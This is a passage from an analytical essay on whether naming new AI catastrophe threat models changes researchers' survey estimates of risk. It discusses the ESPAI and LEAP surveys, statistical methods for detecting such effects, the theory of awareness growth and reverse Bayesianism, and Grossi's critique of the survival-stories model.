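Even an accurate record of who already knew an idea would not be enough to isolate its effect. Newcomers and well-informed people arrived at the Harvard lecture with similar estimates, so an analyst with only those answers would have concluded that knowing the arguments makes no difference. Yet the lecture changed the newcomers' estimates most. Kestin and Soares report that afterward, people with more earlier exposure tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25), so a survey taken only then would have suggested that familiarity makes people less worried.

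A likely explanation is that people who knew little but already felt uneasy were more likely to come. Among the wider public or machine-learning researchers, some other kind of selection will link what people know with what they already believe. Comparing people who have heard of an idea with those who haven't therefore mixes the effect of the idea with the effect of whatever led some people to hear of it.

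### Changes that cancel out

A researcher's total risk estimate can stay the same when one threat model gains probability and another loses it. For example, if she gives a new path 2% and lowers her estimate for sudden takeover from 6% to 4%, her total doesn't change. This could have happened among specialists, since 69% of those in the 2020 survey had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario.

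There is less sign that machine-learning researchers lost faith in the older threat model. ESPAI has no question about the probability of Bostrom's scenario, but it has questions about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. Bostrom's scenario depends on a rapid gain of this kind. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 10% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers who had lost faith in the older threat model would probably have lowered these answers.

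Answers about Stuart Russell's argument changed more. The share of respondents who ranked the problem he describes among the most important in the field fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023, though, as thezvi says, that drop may be noise. None of these questions measures how respondents divide their risk estimates among scenarios, so the answers can't rule out that a higher estimate for one scenario was offset by lower estimates for others.

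### Extending a trend

Analysts who can't run an experiment often use an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to readings from before an event, extend it, and treat the gap between the extended trend and the later readings as the event's effect. A hospital might count infections every week for two years, introduce a hand-washing rule, and check whether the count falls below the earlier trend. The method requires enough early readings to show the trend and the usual fluctuations around it. The analyst must also assume that nothing else affected the series at the same time and that the measurement method stayed the same.

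ESPAI has only one result from before the 2019 threat models, so there is no earlier trend to extend. It has two from before Shah and colleagues published on goal misgeneralization in October 2022. The mean estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, and a straight line through those points reaches 15% in October 2023. The actual mean was 9%, so extending the trend would attribute a six-point drop to the paper. Including the 7% mean that Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 shrinks the apparent drop to about four points. Neither figure deserves any weight, because two or three results can't show how much the mean fluctuates when no new threat model is named.

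A new ESPAI wave could be compared with four earlier waves to estimate the effect of naming gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups. But it would follow nearly two years of very fast progress in AI, so it would be even harder to argue that nothing else had affected the estimates.

### Comparing two groups' changes

The other common method, difference-in-differences, needs fewer measurements because it uses a comparison group. The analyst measures the change in a group that the event affected and subtracts the change in a group that it didn't. If risk estimates rise by five points among readers of an essay and by three among non-readers, the estimated effect is two points. The subtraction removes the influence of anything that moved both groups equally, such as the release of a famous AI system. The method relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed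 by the same amount without the essay.

No survey of total risk has separately recorded the estimates of people who had read a given threat model and people who had not. An analyst could treat specialists as the readers and machine-learning researchers as the non-readers, but the two groups have been surveyed with different questions, and results from specialist surveys held months apart have differed by more than any plausible effect of one threat model. The comparison would also assume that both groups' estimates would have changed by the same amount without the threat model. That is doubtful, because ChatGPT may have surprised ordinary researchers more than specialists who had spent years preparing for such systems.

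A second option is to compare two questions instead of two groups. Goal misgeneralization concerns loss of control, so it should raise answers about "human inability to control" AI more than answers about AI advances in general. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for inability to control fell by 1.1 points and the mean for AI advances rose by 0.5, so the estimated effect is −1.6 points. The two questions had only 162 and 149 answers in 2022, and sampling error alone makes the data compatible with any effect from about −7 to +4 points. More answers would not fix a second problem, which is that loss of control is one of the things AI advances could lead to. A reader of the paper would therefore have reason to raise both answers, and the subtraction would remove part of the effect.

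### The same people in 2016 and 2019

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the 2019 threat models. Besides their main sample, they wrote to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016, and 84 replied. They kept the 2016 definition of high-level machine intelligence for this group. The main fieldwork ran from mid-September to mid-October 2019, about six months after "What failure looks like" and three months after "Risks from learned optimization". GPT-3 and ChatGPT had not yet been released. Because the 84 had also answered in 2016, a change in who answered can't explain a change in their results.

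Sixty-eight people answered the question about long-run outcomes in both years. Zhang and colleagues scored the five outcomes from −2 ("extremely bad") to +2 ("extremely good") and weighted each score by the probability the respondent gave that outcome. The average was 0.48 in 2016 and fell by only 0.006 (standard error 0.092).

The result is less decisive than it looks. The data can't exclude a rise of around seven percentage points in the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome. The 95% interval for the change in score runs from about −0.19 to +0.17, and moving one percentage point to "extremely bad", taken proportionally from the other four outcomes, lowers the score by about 0.027. The score also can't detect a shift towards both extremes at once, because the two would cancel out. Finally, few of these 68 people are likely to have read either publication within months of its appearance,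 because both were aimed at people who already worked on AI safety.

The average score across the two surveys' full samples rose from 0.52 to about 0.60, a shift towards optimism just after researchers named two new ways for AI to go wrong. This change is easy to misread, because it is not statistically significant (p = 0.08) and most of the 2019 respondents were new and saw a different definition.

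### What the steady median shows

One could argue that there is no need to isolate the effect, because the simplest explanation of the ESPAI results is that new threat models don't change researchers' minds. Researchers named three new threat models between the 2016 and 2023 waves, yet the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%. The wording of the question hardly changed. The question also assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so respondents' answers shouldn't change just because they think such intelligence has become more likely.

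One reply is that rounding makes the median a poor guide. Almost nobody answers 7%, so thezvi puts the "real" median for the 2023 extinction questions at about 8%, instead of the reported 5% or 10%. Rounding could also hide a gradual rise between survey waves.

Researchers' support for work on reducing AI risks also grew, even though their median risk estimate stayed the same. According to AI Impacts, a third of respondents in 2022 and 2023 wanted society to give this research "much more" priority, over twice the share in 2016.

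The most important reply is that if only a small share of respondents had heard of the new threat models, the median would have stayed at 5% however strongly those people reacted. The steady median is evidence against the claim that most machine-learning researchers learned of new dangers and therefore raised their estimates substantially. Such a change would have shown up even in rounded answers, unless something equally large pushed the other way. But the steady median doesn't show whether people who knew about a threat model responded to it.

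### How small an effect a survey can detect

Suppose that two separate surveys have n₁ and n₂ respondents, and that individual answers have a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the difference between their means is

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. But a survey would miss a true effect of exactly that size half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured difference smaller as larger. For an 80% probability of detection, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors.

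The table assumes s is 23 percentage points, close to the 24 among specialists in 2026. For people who answer twice, it assumes individual changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, roughly what the Harvard results imply.

| Comparison | Standard error | Stands out from chance | Detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 and 2023, question on AI advances (149 and 1,321 answers) | 2.0 points | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
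| Two waves with 1,321 answers each | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Two separate surveys of 75 people | 3.8 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| The same 75 people, asked twice | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

These are the best cases because they account only for sampling error. They also describe the average across all respondents, so those who have never heard of the threat model dilute its effect.

Realistic effects may be much smaller. Suppose every respondent learns of a new path to catastrophe that their earlier estimate left out, and gives it a 1% chance. The mean estimate of total risk would then rise by 0.84 percentage points from about 16%. To detect that rise reliably, each of two separate survey waves would need almost 12,000 answers to the question, more than four times the number of people who took the whole 2023 survey. Larger surveys alone are therefore unlikely to isolate the effect.

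### A study that could isolate the effect

An experimenter can create the missing comparison by deciding at random who reads about a new threat model first. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in what they know, how worried they are and which news they follow, so the group that hasn't read about it supplies an estimate of T₀. The authors of a new threat model would have to share a draft before publishing it, so that nobody in the comparison group had seen it. The study could then run as follows:

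1. Ask everyone for total risk, the chance of slow and rapid progress, and the risk in each case. These questions should come before any list of scenarios, because naming the parts of a risk can raise estimates of the whole.
2. Ask people to write down the paths to catastrophe they can think of, then to mark which ones they recognise on a list. The list should include an invented name to catch people who claim to know everything.
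3. Ask for scenario shares, with separate entries for unlisted scenarios that respondents could describe and for those they couldn't.
4. Assign each person at random to read about the new threat model, an older one or an unrelated subject in AI. The texts should be equally long, and the first two equally alarming.
5. Repeat the questions straight afterwards and again six months later, and ask what people have read in the meantime.

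The older threat model is included as a comparison because any vivid account of catastrophe might raise estimates. If both warnings have the same effect, the new idea added nothing beyond a reminder. The scenario shares would show whether estimates for individual scenarios changed but cancelled out, leaving the total the same. The written answers would identify people who had already thought of the new path. Researchers do volunteer such answers. In ESPAI 2023, 115 people added an "other" worry to the list of eleven scenarios.

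Some people won't read what the experimenters send, and some of the comparison group will find the essay on their own after publication. Suppose that by the six-month survey 80% of the first group and 10% of the comparison group have read it, and that the two groups' average changes differ by 1.4 points. If being assigned the essay matters only because it leads people to read it, the effect per reader is 1.4 / (0.8 − 0.1) = 2 points.

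To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two groups, the study would need about 565 people in each of its three groups, or roughly 1,700 in all. At the $50 that ESPAI paid per response, a first session and one follow-up would cost about $170,000 in payments. The study would probably need more people than this, because some would drop out and answers drift more over six months than over one evening.

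LEAP is the obvious place to try a smaller version because its organisers can already match members' answers over time. In the wave on catastrophic risk, they also asked what would cause a less extreme AI disaster, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, so the panel has experience forecasting causes as well as overall risk. But if the organisers split the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice in 2025 and 2026 into two groups, they could reliably detect only a difference of about four points or more. They would also need a broader question than the one about mass deaths, because a bloodless coup or a gradual loss of control might not cause any.

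## Do the AI records fit proportional rescaling?

Reverse Bayesianism constrains only the ratios between the probabilities of paths a person already knew, so testing it on AI estimates requires separate figures for those paths.

### A test of ratios

Suppose a researcher gives 30% to a sudden takeover by one AI system and 20% to an AI-driven war, then recognises a third path and gives it 10%. Proportional rescaling shrinks each of her old figures by a tenth.

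| | Before | Fits the rule | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 30% | 27% | 22% |
| War | 20% | 18% | 23% |
| New path | not considered | 10% | 10% |
| No catastrophe | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| **Takeover divided by war** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **0.96** |

Whether or not she follows the rule, the two old paths together lose five points and total risk rises to 55%. A survey that recorded only the total, or that combined the two old paths, could not show whether she followed it.

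The test requires answers from the same people before and after they recognise the new path, with probabilities for at least two old paths each time. In between, they must learn nothing else that bears on the old paths. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) shows why with a model of someone who becomes aware of new possibilities and learns evidence at the same time. Her credences follow reverse Bayesianism only if the evidence rules out none of the old possibilities.

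More generally, if L(A) is how probable the evidence would be if path A were the true one, the evidence changes the ratio as follows:

P'(A) / P'(B) = P(A) / P(B) × L(A) / L(B).

The researcher's ratio would fall from 1.5 to 0.96 if she had learned of evidence that was about 1.6 times as probable given war as given takeover. In that case, she could have followed the rule perfectly when she recognised the new path.

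Organisers could run the test on scenario shares without knowing anyone's total risk. In the case that fits the rule, takeover's share falls from 60% to 49% and war's falls from 40% to 33%, but their ratio is still 1.5. Rounding also distorts shares less than absolute probabilities. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% would have to write 3% and 2% for the two paths, and a change of one point in either figure would change the ratio a lot.

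Group averages can't test for proportional rescaling, however, because their ratio can change even when each person's ratio stays the same. Imagine that one person gives takeover 30% and war 10%, while another gives them 5% and 20%. The averages are 17.5% for takeover and 15% for war. The first person then gives a new path 50%, which halves her old figures, and the second gives it 0%. Both have kept their ratios, but the averages are now 10% for takeover and 12.5% for war, so war ranks higher.

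### What the existing records allow

No AI record meets these conditions. The 89 people whom Kestin and Soares surveyed before and after the Harvard lecture gave only a total. LEAP has matched answers about AI's overall impact, but its members have estimated catastrophe only once. The 2020 specialist survey collected shares for several scenarios, but also only once.

The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison is the 69% of specialists in that survey who recalled lowering their probability for "Superintelligence". Proportional rescaling would produce such a fall, but so would other changes. Suppose a specialist gave the scenario a 50% share in her first year and 35% in 2020. Here are three ways she could have got there:

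| | First year | Rescaled for a new scenario | Lost faith in "Superintelligence" | Split takeover in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 50% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| War | 20% | 14% | 26% | 20% |
| Misuse | 10% | 7% | 13% | 10% |
| Everything else | 20% | 14% | 26% | 20% |
| Influence-seeking | not considered | 30% | 0% | 15% |

She would report the same fall in all three cases. Her figure for war would distinguish them, because it would fall if she rescaled, rise if she lost faith and stay the same if she split takeover in two. But the published results give the direction of change only for "Superintelligence". The ratio of war to misuse wouldn't help, because war is twice as probable as misuse in every column.

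A specialist who splits takeover in two had pictured only one way for AI to take over, so "takeover" and "Superintelligence" meant the same thing to her. Learning of influence-seeking refines her idea of "takeover", which includes it, but expands her awareness beyond "Superintelligence", which does not. Mahtani expects such mixed cases to be extremely common, because people often know one way something can happen before they discover there are many. The result of a ratio test then depends on which label the survey uses. The specialist's ratio of takeover to war stays at 2.5, but her ratio of "Superintelligence" to war falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

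The other 31% of respondents are slightly hard to explain under strict proportional rescaling, which requires anyone who gave a new scenario any probability to lower the old one. Some may have entered the field when the newer scenarios were already familiar, some may have taken the probability from "other" instead, and some may have forgotten a small reduction.

The AI records are therefore not evidence for or against proportional rescaling. The best evidence that people follow the rule still comes from experiments with balls and marbles, where the new possibility gave participants no information about the old ones.

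### Where the new probability comes from

A catch-all makes another test possible. If people carve a new path out of "other scenarios", their total risk should stay the same and "other" should shrink. In the 2020 survey, the mean total risk was 23% and the mean share for "other" was 25%, which leaves room for about

23% × 25% ≈ 6 percentage points.

If a new path gets more than that, the excess must come from the named scenarios or from "no catastrophe".

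The six points are only a rough guide, because multiplying two averages doesn't give the average of the products. For example, two people could give total risks of 40% and 6%, and shares for "other" of 10% and 40%. Their averages match the survey's, but the risk they assign to "other" is 4 points and 2.4 points, or 3.2 on average. If they swapped shares, the average would be 8.3 points. Multiplying the survey's medians, 10% and 20%, gives only 2 points. The rule against estimating unfamiliar scenarios adds to the uncertainty, since the people who gave a share for "other" may not be the same people who gave a total.

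Suppose the organisers asked the same specialists again and added gradual disempowerment to the list. For simplicity, assume each of them gave the average answers in 2020 and now gives gradual disempowerment a probability of 3%.

| | 2020 | Carved out of "other" | Rescaled, total risk fixed | Rescaled, including "no catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 23% | 23% | 23% | 25.3% |
| Share for the five old scenarios | 75% | 75% | 65.2% | 66.1% |
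| Share for "other" | 25% | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| Share for the new path | not listed | 13.0% | 13.0% | 11.9% |

"Other" shrinks in every case, so a smaller "other" would be weak evidence that the new path came out of it. A steady total would also be inconclusive, because people could have rescaled all the scenarios within a fixed total. Carving out is the only case in which the five old scenarios keep their 75% and "other" and the new path together still make up 25%. The ratio test can't distinguish carving out from the other cases, because the ratios among the five old scenarios are the same in every column.

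If the organisers reused the old list unchanged, anyone who saw gradual disempowerment as a separate scenario would have to put it under "other". People who had taken its probability from "other" would repeat their 2020 answers exactly, as would people who had never heard of it. People who had rescaled every category proportionally would raise "other" to about 34% or 35%.

Respondents with no real opinion could produce a figure close to the new path's share in the table, because an even split among seven options gives each 14.3%. The organisers could show the old list to a random half of the specialists to measure how much the extra option changed the answers.

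### The steady ESPAI median

ESPAI's steady 5% median is about equally probable whether researchers treated each new threat model as a more detailed version of a catastrophe they had already counted (refinement), most respondents hadn't heard of the new threat models, or changes in their estimates cancelled out. It therefore doesn't favour refinement over either of the other explanations.

An unchanged estimate doesn't even rule out the kind of rescaling that raises total risk. If someone at 5% recognises a new path outside everything she had considered and gives it 1%, her total becomes 5.95%, which she would probably still round to 5%. To raise her total to 10%, the next common answer, the new path would need a probability of about 5.3%.

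Asking respondents about each path separately could distinguish these cases. A respondent who had refined her estimate could describe the new path and give it part of an existing share, whereas one who hadn't heard of it could do neither. A respondent whose estimate stayed the same because two changes cancelled out would report a lower absolute risk for at least one old path. ESPAI has not asked for these figures.

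### Grossi's application to AI risk

*What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) comes closest to applying the theory of awareness growth to estimates of AI risk. It discusses a model from *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026, first published in 2025), in which humanity can survive in four ways. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful systems arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

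Grossi then points out that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. He divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. If alignment has failed, only the second kind is left, so he cuts oversight's chance of success from 50% to 25%. The risk becomes

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%.

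Separating out a third kind of oversight, which depends on a successful ban, raises the figure to 10.4%. Grossi describes the first increase as roughly 33%, but it is 50%.

His total risk has gone up by half, even though he has only drawn a finer distinction and observed nothing new. His estimates also fail the ratio test, because survival through alignment (12.5%) was at first twice as probable as survival through oversight (6.25%) and is four times as probable after the refinement.

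A defender of the rule could reply that the original 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment had failed, so all of it should go to methods that don't need aligned AI. Grossi's method also overstates the change. Bayes' rule would divide the probability of the excluded methods among everything left, which gives oversight a 33% chance and a total risk of 8.3%. Still, lowering the estimate for oversight seems reasonable, because noticing how much oversight depends on alignment is a reason to expect less of it.

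Grossi also doubts that anyone can put a number on a catch-all. He adds "other survival stories" to the model with a 50% chance of failing, which halves the risk to 3.1%. If that entry is really four stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk drops to 0.4%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a figure or even a range, and so probably no sensible basis for estimating the risk of catastrophe without making some assumption about the catch-all.

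The drop to 0.4% depends on giving every newly named story its own 50% chance of success. Under the simple refinement rule, the four stories would share the catch-all's existing chance of success, so each would have about an 84% chance of failing and total risk would stay at 3.1%. The example therefore works better as a warning about unpacking than as proof that a catch-all can't have a probability.

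In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer a related objection from Leonard Dung, who had suggested a fifth survival story in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. They gladly add it and agree that missing stories make their estimate an upper limit, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. If you might list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons he would miss it, it would be strange if he stayed away for some other reason. But people have long experience of why friends miss parties and none of surviving advanced AI, and Dung had just found a story missing from the list.

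### What a failed test would mean

Suppose a future survey found that the ratios between people's estimates for the old paths had changed after someone named a new threat model. People might have reasoned badly, proportional rescaling might be the wrong rule, or they might have learned something about the old paths from the publication.

That last explanation will usually be available, because a new possibility can change what old evidence means. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner, who said she was working late, enter your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, though you have seen nothing new. Considering gradual disempowerment could similarly make influence-seeking seem less likely. A researcher might have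 taken AI's growing role in business decisions as a sign that AI systems seek influence, then realise that managers may hand over decisions simply to save money. She would then have good reason to lower her probability of influence-seeking relative to that of war.

If the publication contained no such information, the verdict would depend on a question that philosophers have not settled. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a principle they call Awareness Rigidity, under which each old possibility should keep its old probability on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. The researcher who moved to 27% and 18% satisfies it, because dividing both figures by 0.9 gives 30% and 20% again. In a survey that asks for a single main cause, the new path excludes the old ones, so anyone who follows the principle also keeps the old ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reject the principle for refinement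 but leave open whether a rational person can violate it when her awareness expands, and therefore whether she can fail the test.

Old ratios may also need to change because they were poor to begin with, and proportional rescaling preserves any mistake in them. Carlsmith warns against staying consistent with past views at the expense of being reasonable now, and thinks that someone who has gone from 0.1% to 10% in a year should just say "oops". A researcher who rethought all her estimates after a new threat model was named could fail the test and end up with better estimates.

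Passing the test on average would be weak evidence too, because respondents can draw opposite conclusions from the same information. If half of them raised a ratio and the other half lowered it, the average might not move. The essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that people reach opposite conclusions when they divide up the possible futures differently. They might do so, for example, after hearing that a new AI model has found many unknown software flaws. One commenter replied that the everyday world contains more than enough evidence for an ideal reasoner to settle such disagreements, but survey respondents are not ideal reasoners.

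An experiment could separate the effect of evidence from the effect of awareness by including a group that reads the same facts about the old paths but nothing about the new one. If that group's ratios changed as much as the ratios of people who read the whole essay, the facts would be enough to explain the change. A larger change among readers of the whole essay would suggest that learning about the new path had its own effect, and researchers could ask those readers why they thought the new path made one old path more likely than another.
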